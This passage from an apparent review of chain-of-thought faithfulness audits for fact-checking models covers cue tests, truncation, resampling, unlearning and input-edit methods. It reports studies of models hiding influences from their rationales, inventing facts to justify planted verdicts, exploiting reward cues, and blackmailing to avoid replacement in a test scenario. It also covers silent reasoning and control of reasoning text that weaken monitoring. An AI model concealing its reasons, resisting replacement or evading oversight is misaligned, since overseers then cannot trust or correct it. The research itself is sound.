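| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91 → 75% | 45 → 23% | 63.4 → 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91 → 56% | 29 → 8% | 75.8 → 84.0% |

After seeing the reasoning, Qwen3-8B accepted 88.0 percent of all answers, up from 57.8 percent. Claude instead rejected more of the right answers, 44 percent compared with 9 percent before. A judge can reject a right answer because the reasoning that comes with it is poor. Claude's agreement with the truth still rose, but only because wrong answers were much more common than right ones in this set, and its balanced accuracy fell from 81 to 74 percent.

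To find out what influenced the judges, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The answers stayed the same, but GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6 to 18.4 percent, and DeepSeek's from 24.4 to 1.0 percent. When the same statements came at the end, GPT-4o still accepted 39.2 percent. The judges were clearly responding at least partly to how smoothly the text read.

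An auditor can limit this effect by giving the checker a single step with the evidence and withholding the verdict and the rest of the rationale. Chain-of-Verification uses separate prompts for much the same reason. Ordinary software is the safer choice for any check it can do, such as recalculating a percentage.

Planted errors are also a useful test of the checker, because their location is known. Hu, Ahir and colleagues planted errors in structured records and counted how many each checker found. Their software caught every error in the order of memory operations, while GPT-4.1 caught between none and half of them, depending on the type of bug. Mistral Large caught nearly all the planted errors of most kinds, but on some checks it raised false alarms in up to 26 percent of cases. When language models judged ordinary prose explanations as a whole, they reported no flaw in 86.8 percent of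 the cases where the software had found one in the structured record. Some of those flaws may not have been in the prose, since the models and the software examined different texts. For the bus-budget claim, an auditor could take a sound rationale, change the 2011 figure from 30 to 28 million, and mix the altered version with unaltered rationales to measure misses and false alarms.

Human checkers have trouble agreeing. Five annotators judged each step in REVEAL after three rounds of pilot work. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences. In 18 percent of the chains, at least one step had no label that three or more annotators chose. Disputes over facts were often about how much background knowledge to assume, and disputes over inferences often involved calculations or units. At least two people should therefore judge the same sample in a human audit,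 and the published results should include how often they disagreed.

### Why a pass is not evidence of faithfulness

This audit only compares texts with one another, and none of them records how the model reached its verdict. Even a perfect checker would pass the bus-budget rationale that leaves out the influence of the speaker's name, because the evidence supports its figures, and its conclusion follows from those figures and matches the verdict.

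How much a pass should change an auditor's mind depends on how often unfaithful rationales pass too. If faithful ones pass with probability p and unfaithful ones with probability q, a pass multiplies the odds that the rationale is faithful by

p / q.

When the evidence clearly settles a claim, a capable model can write a sound argument for the right verdict regardless of how it reached that verdict. The rationale is then almost certain to pass the audit whether or not it explains the verdict, so a pass barely changes the odds that it does. A pass can even lower those odds, because a rationale that faithfully records how the model misread a figure fails the audit, while one composed after the verdict may contain no mistakes.

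A pass should mean more when a cue pushes the model towards a wrong verdict, since a rationale supporting that verdict has to distort or omit evidence. But the checker still has to detect the distortion or omission. In *Explainable Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*, Serafeimidi (2025) told models that claims were false. Their verdicts often followed the planted label, yet an automatic grader's groundedness scores barely changed. To find out whether a verdict depends on the written reasoning, an auditor has to change the reasoning and see whether the verdict changes too.

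## Testing whether the verdict depends on the written steps

Suppose a checker writes three sentences about the bus-budget claim and then answers "refuted".

1. The budget fell from 50 to 41 million in 2023, a cut of 18 percent.
2. In 2011 it fell from 40 to 30 million, a cut of 25 percent.
3. So the 2023 cut was not the largest.

An auditor can alter the model's written steps, give them back to the model as its own, and see whether it reaches the same verdict. This is easiest with open-weight models, which the auditor can run directly. Many commercial services hide part of a reasoning model's chain of thought or do not let users write the beginning of it.

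### Cutting, altering and replacing the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), at the AI company Anthropic, used four such interventions in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The table shows them applied to the bus-budget rationale.

| Intervention | What the model receives after the claim and the accounts | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short | Sentence 1 only | Gives a verdict at once |
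| Insert a mistake | Sentence 1, then "In 2011 it fell from 40 to 30 million, a cut of 15 percent" | Continues the reasoning, then gives a verdict |
| Paraphrase | "Spending dropped by 9 million in 2023, which is 18 percent" | Continues the reasoning, then gives a verdict |
| Replace with filler | A row of dots as long as the rationale | Gives a verdict at once |

If the model answers "supported" after sentence 1 alone, the rest of the text probably changed the verdict to "refuted". If it still answers "refuted", writing the rest was not necessary for that verdict. But the model may have compared the two years anyway, because the accounts are still in the prompt and it can work out the percentages internally. The full rationale would then describe the computation correctly, even though removing most of the text did not change the verdict.

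The inserted mistake must be one that should change the verdict. Writing 20 percent instead of 25 would still leave the 2011 cut larger, but writing 15 percent would reverse the comparison. If the verdict then switches to "supported", this suggests that the model took the figure from its own text without rechecking the accounts. If the verdict stays the same, the auditor should read how the reasoning continued. A model that writes "wait, 10/40 is 25 percent" has used the sentence and corrected it. If the model instead accepts 15 percent, concludes that the 2023 cut was the largest and still answers "refuted", it seems not to have based its verdict on the written steps.

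Paraphrasing the written steps should not change the verdict. If it does, either the paraphrase lost a detail or the exact wording carried information that a reader would miss. Lanham and colleagues looked for this hidden information and found little sign of it, since accuracy hardly changed when they paraphrased the steps. Replacing the steps with filler text gave no benefit over answering without steps, as in earlier tests by Wei and colleagues.

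How much the answers depended on the written reasoning varied widely by task. Having the chain of thought changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on three of the eight multiple-choice tasks, but more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. This dependence was not closely related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, answers depended on the reasoning more than they did on most other tasks, but the reasoning hardly improved accuracy.

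On most of the tasks, dependence on the written steps also fell with model size above about 13 billion parameters. Lanham and colleagues saw a similar pattern on addition problems, where dependence rose with the number of terms and fell with model size. These models are old and the percentages are out of date, but the pattern makes sense because a model depends on its written steps mostly when it can't solve the problem without them.

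Some verdicts change between runs even without inserted mistakes. If inserting mistakes changes 30 of 100 verdicts and plain reruns change 8, the mistakes account for roughly 22 of the changes.

### Removing a step from the parameters

Editing a written step doesn't change what the model knows, so the model can still use the fact that the step expressed. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek and colleagues (2025) targeted the knowledge itself through unlearning, which is further training that makes a model less able to produce some piece of information. They had a model write its reasoning, trained it to forget one step, and asked the question again without a chain of thought. They also checked that the model still worked normally on other material, because general damage could also change its answer.

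If making the model forget a step changes its answer, the model was probably using the information in that step, whether or not the written words had any influence. Tests that cut or alter the written steps rely on a different idea of faithfulness. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues note in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) that some researchers count an explanation as faithful only if changing it changes the answer, while Tutek and colleagues hold that it can be faithful even if changing it does not.

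Unlearning would help little with the bus-budget claim because the figures are in the prompt. A model trained to forget that the 2011 cut was 25 percent could read the accounts again. Unlearning is better suited to claims that a model checks from memory, such as the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. If the model forgets where the band formed and still answers "supported", either the forgetting was incomplete or the verdict rested on something else, perhaps a general sense that the claim sounds right.

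### Resampling from one sentence onward

When researchers write a mistake into a model's reasoning, the sentence is usually one the model would not have produced at that point, and the model may react to the oddness as much as to the content. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had the model write the replacement itself. They deleted a chosen sentence and everything after it, then let the model continue from there, 100 times for each sentence in their main experiment. They compared the outcomes with those the model reached when the original sentence was left in place.

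A deleted idea often comes back. If the auditor deletes the sentence about 2011, the model still has the accounts and may well mention 2011 two sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the content stayed away, and counted the attempts this took, which they call the sentence's resilience. They measured its importance as

D(p′ ‖ p) = Σ p′(a) log [p′(a) / p(a)],

where p(a) is the probability of outcome a with the sentence in place, p′(a) is its probability without the sentence, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The result is 0 if the sentence makes no difference.

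In an invented example, the model answers "refuted" in 95 percent of runs and "supported" in the rest when the 2011 sentence is in place. After the auditor deletes the sentence, 82 of 100 new runs end in "refuted", which gives the sentence an importance of 0.11 and makes it look minor. But in 80 of the 100 new runs, the model mentions 2011 again. Only 6 of the other 20 runs end in "refuted", and the importance calculated from those 20 alone is 1.50.

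The second figure is a better guide to what the comparison contributes, but the 20 runs are not a random selection. A model that never looks at 2011 may have made other mistakes in the same run, and those could have caused some of the wrong verdicts.

Macar and colleagues tried the method on four reasoning models in a test scenario where an AI system can threaten to reveal a man's affair to avoid being replaced. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003, even though they look like the motive. They were also the easiest kind to remove, taking about one to four attempts. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more. Similarly, a claim checker might write "politicians often exaggerate their cuts" without that sentence affecting its verdict. The test covers only the written sentence,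 however, so a model could still have the motive, or the suspicion of politicians, without writing it down.

The same experiments give some reason to doubt tests that use handwritten edits. The team inserted sentences expressing things like doubt or ethical concern at influential points in the reasoning. Sentences written by hand, taken from other models or taken from the same model's other runs had almost no effect on how often the models resorted to blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail.

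The difference between handwritten and resampled sentences was much smaller in the text right after the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the plan shifted after 64.7 percent of the handwritten sentences and 67.4 percent of the resampled ones. The models probably returned to their original plan more often after a sentence that did not fit. So a handwritten mistake that fails to change a verdict is rather weak evidence that the verdict does not depend on the text.

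For the bus-budget claim, the auditor could resample the 2011 sentence many times and keep the versions in which the model miscalculates the percentage on its own. A strong model may never make that error, which would leave the auditor with no natural mistake to use in the test.

### A fact-checking model that settles its verdict early

Devasier applied interventions of this kind to fact verification, using the diffusion model LLaDA-8B. LLaDA starts with a row of blanks, 64 in this study, instead of writing from left to right. At each step it predicts all the blanks at once from the claim, the evidence and whatever it has already filled in, then fills in the one token with the highest probability. It can therefore fill in the verdict before, during or after writing the rationale, regardless of where the verdict appears in the output. A researcher can also fix any part of the output and let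 the model fill in the rest, to test whether the rationale influences the verdict and whether the verdict influences the rationale.

The claims came from AVeriTeC's development set of 500. The model received the human-collected questions and answers as evidence and chose between two labels, "True" for supported and "False" for refuted. This kept the verdict to a single token and left about 48 tokens for the rationale, enough for a sentence or two. Longer outputs often revealed the verdict in the rationale, which would have made the later tests harder to interpret.

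Devasier first asked three models for the two parts in either order. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Model | Verdict first | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 69.7 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.5 | 88.0 |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2 | 89.0 |

The order made little difference to any of the models. Each figure comes from a single run, so gaps of one to three points may be chance. Qwen3-8B also had its thinking mode on, so it had already reasoned at length before writing either part. Only the LLaMA row compares an ordinary model's verdicts with and without reasoning beforehand.

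LLaDA's results have another explanation. The model filled in the verdict within the first few generation steps, long before it completed the rationale, whether the prompt asked for the verdict or the rationale first. Devasier suggests that choosing between two verdicts with the evidence supplied is easy enough for the model to do at once.

He then blocked the verdict until the model had filled in a set share of its 64 tokens.

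| Share of the text written before the verdict | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The first quarter probably didn't reduce accuracy because it contained hardly any reasoning. The required output format alone took up 10 to 16 tokens. After that, accuracy fell steadily. Devasier tracked the model's prediction for the blocked token and found that it often favoured the right verdict early on, then switched as the text accumulated. He calls this refinement drift. Blocking the verdict also forces the model to fill in its blanks in an unusual order, which could account for some of the lost accuracy.

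Two further tests separated the verdict's influence on the rationale from the rationale's influence on the verdict. In the first, Devasier fixed the wrong verdict in place and had LLaDA write a rationale around it. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, classified the rationales. In 44 percent of cases, LLaDA contradicted the given verdict and wrote a rationale for the correct one. In the other 56 percent, it rationalized the wrong verdict, with faulty logic (37 percent of all cases), invented facts (13 percent) or some other failure (6 percent).

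In the second test, he kept these corrupted rationales unchanged, masked words such as "true" and "unsupported" that would give the answer away, and had LLaDA fill in only the verdict. The verdict was right 57.3 percent of the time with the corrupted rationales and 97.1 percent of the time with the justifications written by AVeriTeC's human annotators.

One claim, which is true, was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed as a Supreme Court justice on 26 October 2020. The evidence confirmed the appointment but contained no dates. When LLaDA had to justify the verdict "False", it wrote that the confirmation had taken place on 26 September. When it then had to choose a verdict given that sentence, it rejected the claim.

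After reading the corrupted rationales, LLaDA judged only 17.2 percent of the true claims correctly, but 73.4 percent of the false ones, so the rationales were far more likely to make it reject a true claim than accept a false one. These two rates average to 57.3 percent only if about 29 percent of the claims were true. On such a set, a checker that always answered "False" would be right about 71 percent of the time, and LLaDA did hardly better than that with the longest delay.

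The 97.1 percent score also needs careful interpretation because the annotators wrote their justifications to explain the correct verdict, and a model can score well by inferring the verdict from such a text. Still, the score is well above the 86 to 89 percent that LLaDA reached with its own rationales, so a good text can correct wrong verdicts, just as a bad one can cause them.

### How early commitment and dependence fit together

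LLaDA's verdict depends heavily on the rationale when the model writes the rationale first, but in an ordinary run it settles the verdict before that. The rationale r is still almost blank at that point, so the model chooses the verdict v from something close to P(v | x), where x is the claim with its evidence. Nothing it writes afterwards can change the verdict. If someone keeps the verdict blank until the end, the model chooses it from P(v | x, r) instead, and any errors in r affect the choice.

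Suppose LLaDA checks the bus-budget claim and miscalculates the 2011 cut as 15 percent. In an ordinary run, it has already answered "False" by then, so the verdict is right but the rationale is faulty. If the verdict is delayed, the same mistake could lead it to answer "True". Auditors could therefore misjudge part of the model's behaviour if they ran only the delayed version and concluded that the rationale normally drives the verdict, or if they looked only at the order of events and concluded that the model doesn't use its rationale.

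A left-to-right model that writes its rationale first can lean towards a verdict internally, but it cannot commit to one in writing until the rationale is finished. Cox and colleagues found that the written rationale can still overturn that leaning.

Devasier's results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, which received evidence that people had already found and wrote very short rationales. Other diffusion models might behave differently, and larger ones might stay coherent over longer texts. Devasier also leaves open whether the drift would appear on problems where each step strictly requires the one before it, as in competition mathematics. A claim that takes four linked searches to settle may be closer to those problems than to the ones he tested.

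### When the reasoning guides the answer and when it follows

Lewis-Lim and colleagues used a finer version of the cutting test on eight left-to-right models. They interrupted the reasoning after every step, asked for an answer, and recorded

cᵢ = P(A | prompt, r₁, …, rᵢ),

the probability that the model gave at that point to A, the answer it would eventually choose. The value c₀ comes from before any reasoning. If a model gave "refuted" a probability of 0.95 from the start and kept it there through all three sentences about the bus budget, the text probably did little more than justify the verdict. If the probability stood at 0.5 until the sentence about 2011 and then jumped to 0.95, that sentence probably mattered.

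The questions were multiple-choice and came from five sets. Most were of types, such as commonsense questions, where a chain of thought does little to improve accuracy. The models fell into three groups.

| Type of model | How often the answer changed after reasoning |
|---|---|
| Standard models, trained to follow instructions | 25% |
| Reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning | 24% |
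| Distilled models, trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 | 65% |

Distilled models relied on the written steps much more than the others did, and often used them to correct a wrong first answer. They also started out less certain, perhaps partly because they were trained on examples that always included long reasoning before the answer. The reasoning models changed their answers about as rarely as the standard ones, but their changes were more often improvements.

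Confidence followed a similar pattern. For standard models it usually stayed flat, except on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it varied more. Among the two reasoning models, confidence was mostly flat for Qwen3-32B and shifted more for QwQ-32B, even when QwQ-32B's final answer stayed the same. In the distilled models, confidence often rose sharply near the end, frequently on the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the whole chain was necessary. But models also tend to state their conclusion in the last step, so confidence would jump there whether or not the earlier steps had led to that conclusion.

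The change in a model's confidence as it reasons is not enough to show whether its rationale is faithful. When the prompt contained a misleading suggestion, some distilled models moved towards the suggested answer as they reasoned. Their reasoning influenced the answer but never mentioned the suggestion. In some cases, reasoning models openly acknowledged the suggestion, but their confidence in the suggested answer was high from the start and the written reasoning barely changed it.

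When building a claim checker, the type of model may therefore matter as much as the prompt. A model trained on another model's chains of thought is more likely to base its verdict on the steps it writes, including any mistakes in them. When a standard model checks a simple claim, its verdict is probably determined before it starts to write.

### When the model does not need the steps

All these tests become harder to interpret as models get better at reasoning without writing out the steps. The newest models are much better at this than those of 2025. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI technical report, that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

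The report measures silent reasoning with mathematics problems that the model must answer without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

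A separate estimate is lower but supports the same conclusion. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports the difficulty, again in minutes of human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate ranges from 8 minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. The range is wide because the model got nearly everything in the test suite right, leaving few problems hard enough to locate its limit. The biggest improvements were on tasks that take several dependent steps, such as looking up one item to find the next. An earlier forecast based on the same suite was that a model could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

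OpenAI's November 2026 study linked better text prediction to better silent reasoning, and found that some changes of architecture also strengthen silent reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can do more steps in sequence without writing them down. If the reports are right, this may explain part of the jump from 6 minutes to 40.

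A person could compare the two cuts in the bus-budget claim in under a minute. It seems very likely that GPT-6 Astra could do so without writing out the steps, and a much weaker model probably could too. If so, truncating the rationale would not change the verdict, whether or not the rationale described the comparison accurately. This is an inference from studies of mathematics and puzzles, not claim checking. A model may still need written notes when a claim requires searching several long documents, if only to keep track of what it has found.

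A model that doesn't need the written steps can still use them. LLaDA did well when it chose its verdict almost immediately, but it followed a bad rationale when it had to read one first. A strong model might also follow a mistake in its own text, or it might notice the mistake and correct it. Only running the tests on that model can show which it does.

### Shaping the reasoning text on request

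A rationale that the verdict depends on could still leave out part of what the model used, particularly if the model can control what it writes while it reasons. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported a test of this ability on 13 reasoning models. Each of the more than 13,000 tasks pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain keywords, use only lowercase letters or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

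The leading models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 percent. They usually understood the instruction, and often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it but continued anyway. Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning reduced it. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, control fell more than tenfold during training.

The later evidence is less comforting. OpenAI's November study concludes that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can both increase a model's control over its reasoning text. This need not contradict the March result, which came from one small model trained on one kind of problem, since the effect may well depend on what the training rewards. According to 凤凰网, AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, although they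 still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

A claim checker's rationale is usually a few hundred words at most, so length would offer little protection. Leaving out a topic may also be easier than writing entirely in lowercase, since OpenAI found that models control some features of their reasoning better than others. All of these tests gave the model an explicit instruction, and AISI has no figures on how often models omit things in normal use.

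Developers do tell models what to leave out of their written reasoning, sometimes for good reasons. A fact-checking organisation might tell its model to discuss only the evidence and never the speaker, so that its published rationales sound impartial. The model could follow that instruction and still let the speaker's name affect the verdict. Cutting the written reasoning, inserting mistakes into it or resampling its sentences would not expose this, because the name never appears there.

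## Testing whether something unmentioned moved the verdict

Pres, Li and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that a single run cannot reveal an influence that the rationale leaves out. When a model leans towards its user's opinion, each answer may look coherent on its own. The problem is visible only when that answer is compared with the one the same model gives to a user with a different opinion.

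### The cue test

The usual test plants a cue that points to a particular label.

1. The model judges the claim without the cue.
2. It judges the same claim, with the same evidence, after the auditor adds the cue.
3. The auditor keeps the cases in which the verdict moved to the cued label.
4. A grader reads the rationales from the second run in those cases and counts how many admit that the cue had an influence.

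The result is an admission rate:

admission rate = (moved verdicts whose rationale admits the cue) / (all moved verdicts)

Suppose a model refutes the bus-budget claim, and the auditor then adds a line from the user: "I'm fairly sure this is true." The model now answers "supported", on the grounds that 18 percent is close to 20, and leaves out 2011. This counts as a verdict moved by something the rationale doesn't mention. Such a rationale is usually called unfaithful, though Zaman and Srivastava dispute that the omission proves it.

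In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the test to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). Turpin and colleagues planted cues in multiple-choice prompts, for example by crediting an answer to an expert or arranging the answers in a pattern. The models of the time chose the cued answers more often, and their chains of thought did not mention the cues.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues repeated the test on reasoning models with six kinds of cue. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25 percent of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent. Chains of thought that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain is not evidence that the model has disclosed the cue. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to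 exploit such cues for reward mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. Each model answered every question once without a cue and once with each of six cues, for a total of 41,832 runs, 5,976 without a cue and 35,856 with one. For a given question, all six cues pointed to the same wrong answer. One cue, which reordered the options, rarely moved the answer. The other five moved it in 10,276 runs, about a third of the runs that used them.

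The models' written reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. For example, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 81.0 and 56.3 percent.

DeepSeek-R1's admission rate in this study was 74.8 percent, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young's cues were more explicit, the grader accepted a broader range of admissions, and the hosted model may have changed between the studies. An admission rate therefore depends on the cues and the grading rule as well as the model, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a fixed property of the model.

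### Which cues models admit

The kind of cue made a large difference.

| Cue in the prompt | Moved answers | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt list this option as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| An automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
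| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Young suggests that models tend to avoid acknowledging deference to an expert or to their own past answers, while their training encourages them to point out rule-breaking. That is plausible, but the prompt about the leaked key also included an instruction to use the information. In some of those admissions, the model may just be stating that it is following that instruction.

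The cues that matter most in claim checking, such as a prominent speaker or a user's opinion, most resemble the professor cue. Models will therefore probably acknowledge them at a rate nearer to 54 percent than 70, with wide variation between models. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader cue in 96.4 percent of cases and the professor cue in 24.2 percent.

All these cues pointed to wrong answers, and models may mention helpful cues less often. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers (2025), who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6 percent of the harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of the helpful ones. If claim checkers behave the same way, a speaker's name that points to the right verdict would usually go unmentioned, and the accuracy score would not reveal its influence.

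The result also depends on which text the grader reads. Young searched the reasoning text and the final answer separately for keywords such as "professor". On average, the keywords appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0 percent and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression. Much of it could instead arise because a keyword search also counts reasoning that merely restates the prompt, and because a final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short. Still, a fact-checking organisation that publishes the final explanation and discards the reasoning text would keep the less informative of the two.

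### Asking the same question in reverse

Tests with planted cues can detect only the influences that somebody thought to plant. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) planted no cues and instead asked models comparison questions in both directions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. If a model answers "no" to both, its answers contradict each other.

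Gemini 2.5 Flash often did this with a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered "no". Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it argued that places on different continents are not south of each other in any practical sense, and incorrectly answered "no" again. In 200 runs of each question, it answered "no" 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

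The full test had 4,834 pairs, with ten answers to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points;
- the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" across all questions of that type;
- the errors went in the direction of the lean.

The rate was 13.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It was much lower for reasoning models, at 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on.

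These low rates are compatible with the 25 and 39 percent that Chen and colleagues found for the same two models, because the two tests use different denominators. The cue test's rate is a percentage of the cases in which something irrelevant had already changed the answer, whereas the reversal test's rate is a percentage of all pairs, including the many on which the model had no difficulty. The reversal test also detects only a bias towards "yes" or "no".

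A model may contradict itself without having composed a rationale to fit a prior leaning. The wording of a question may affect which facts the model recalls, and different facts can lead to different answers. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this explanation less likely, partly because some models kept their facts for one version of a question and altered them for the other, for instance by giving the same film two release dates.

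The test is easy to adapt to claims. For the bus budget, the pair could be:

- "The city cut the bus budget by more in 2023 than in 2011."
- "The city cut the bus budget by more in 2011 than in 2023."

A checker that is biased towards "refuted", perhaps because most of the claims it has been given were false, might refute both. It could reject the first by comparing 18 percent with 25, and the second by arguing that budgets twelve years apart are not comparable. Because the accounts are in the prompt, differences in recall are a less plausible explanation here than in the original test.

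The builder should leave out ties and should not count two verdicts of "not enough evidence" as a contradiction. Each claim also needs several runs to distinguish a lean from random error. A checker with two labels that errs at random on 5 percent of claims will contradict itself on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5 percent of pairs even without a lean. Random errors would fall on different claims from run to run, while a lean produces the same error repeatedly.

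### Editing the input until the verdict changes

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) used software to search for words that influenced a model's answer. In one task, similar to claim verification, the model decided whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it or left it open, and explained its answer. The software inserted words into the input until the answer changed, then checked whether the new explanation contained any of them.

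In one example, the evidence describes a man in a black suit and the statement is "A tall person in a suit." The model judged the statement undecided because not all men are tall. When the software changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model sensibly answered "contradiction", but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person," which doesn't mention the colour.

The team tested four model setups on three datasets. For the worst setup on each dataset, they found an unmentioned edit like this in 37 to 59 percent of cases. The models were small and are now obsolete. The search tried many insertions for each case and needed only one to succeed, so a random insertion would have produced this result much less often.

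Unlike a misleading cue, the word "blue" gives the model a good reason to change its answer. Edits can therefore expose explanations that omit good reasons as well as bad ones. In the bus-budget case, an auditor could insert "provisional" before the 2011 entry. If the verdict changed to "not enough evidence" but the rationale discussed only percentages, the rationale would have omitted the word that changed the verdict.

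A later version, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), checks whether the edit changed the decision and whether the explanation mentions the edit, and gives credit when the two match. Unlike the plain admission rate, it penalises mentions of edits that had no effect. Without that penalty, a model could get a perfect score by citing the speaker in every rationale, and readers could not tell from the rationales which verdicts the speaker had influenced.

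### Changing the reason the model gave

A rationale usually presents some fact as decisive, so an auditor can also change that fact and see whether the verdict follows. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, did this with eight models and settings. The models matched 100 invented clients with financial advisors and rated 100 prompts for risk, each time naming the three factors that had influenced them most. The team then changed each factor f on its own and ran the model three times. They defined

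necessity(f) = share of runs in which changing f changes the decision.

The models' rankings of their three factors correlated with necessity at 0.35 for the advisors and 0.43 for the risk ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. In 57.6 percent of the advisor cases, at least one factor that the model had not named scored higher than the weakest one it had named. That figure overstates the problem because it compares the best of 15 unnamed factors with the worst of three named ones, and with only three runs each, one of the 15 will often score high by chance. The figure was 25.8 percent for the risk-rating prompts, which each contained only three or four risks.

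*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 314 cases in which the factor named in a model's self-report differed from the one that best predicted its choices. Removing the named factor changed the choice in 36.0 percent of cases, while removing the best predictor changed it in 59.2 percent. So the named factors had some effect, but the predictions were a better guide to what influenced the choices than the self-reports were.

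Editing a passage can also affect a verdict just by drawing attention to it. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked models which candidate answer they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. One model's stated reason for rejecting a film was that the film's profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death, the model chose that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead did not change the choice.

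When three small models chose among four options, adding the missing fact moved their choices more than adding an irrelevant sentence. The effect was not reliable with three other models, or with six options. The clearest result was that the same irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when it was added to the rejected candidate's profile than to the profile of an option the model had not mentioned. An auditor who adds "The mayor ordered the cut" to the accounts should therefore also try an irrelevant sentence in the same place, such as one about the city's park benches.

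Models often keep their decision even when their stated reasons no longer hold. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) altered patients' records to remove a model's reasons for excluding them from a clinical trial. Even when the prompt required the model to list every change that would make the patient eligible, it reversed its decision only 57.7 percent of the time.

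An unchanged decision may mean that the stated reason was not the real one, or that a second reason was also sufficient. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) examines the second possibility in explanations of denied requests. In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Their assets are above the limit and they own a suitable home, and either fact bars them. Gemma-4-12B, a Google model, correctly explains that the assets are too high. If the family brings the assets under the limit and applies again, they are still denied because of the home.

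Arunkumar V compared 141,750 explanations from 20 models with seven exact sets of rules. In six of the seven, when several independent reasons for denial applied, fixing only one almost never led to approval. Changing only the facts an explanation cites can reverse a denial if and only if the explanation cites at least one fact from every set of facts that is enough for a denial on its own. Among explanations that fully covered one correct reason, 37 percent failed this condition.

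Software made those decisions, so the study does not measure whether models report the reasons for their own verdicts. But claim checking under an all-parts rule has the same structure. A strict checker can refute the bus-budget claim both because the figure is 18 percent, not 20, and because the 2011 cut was larger. If its rationale cites only the 2011 cut and the auditor shrinks that cut to 10 percent, the checker will still refute the claim because the other reason holds. The rationale may still have been faithful about the reason it gave.

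To avoid this problem, the auditor can ask the checker for all its reasons and change them together. In the housing study, asking for every rule raised the share of explanations that met the condition by 14 to 61 percentage points for 14 open models.

### Designing the audit

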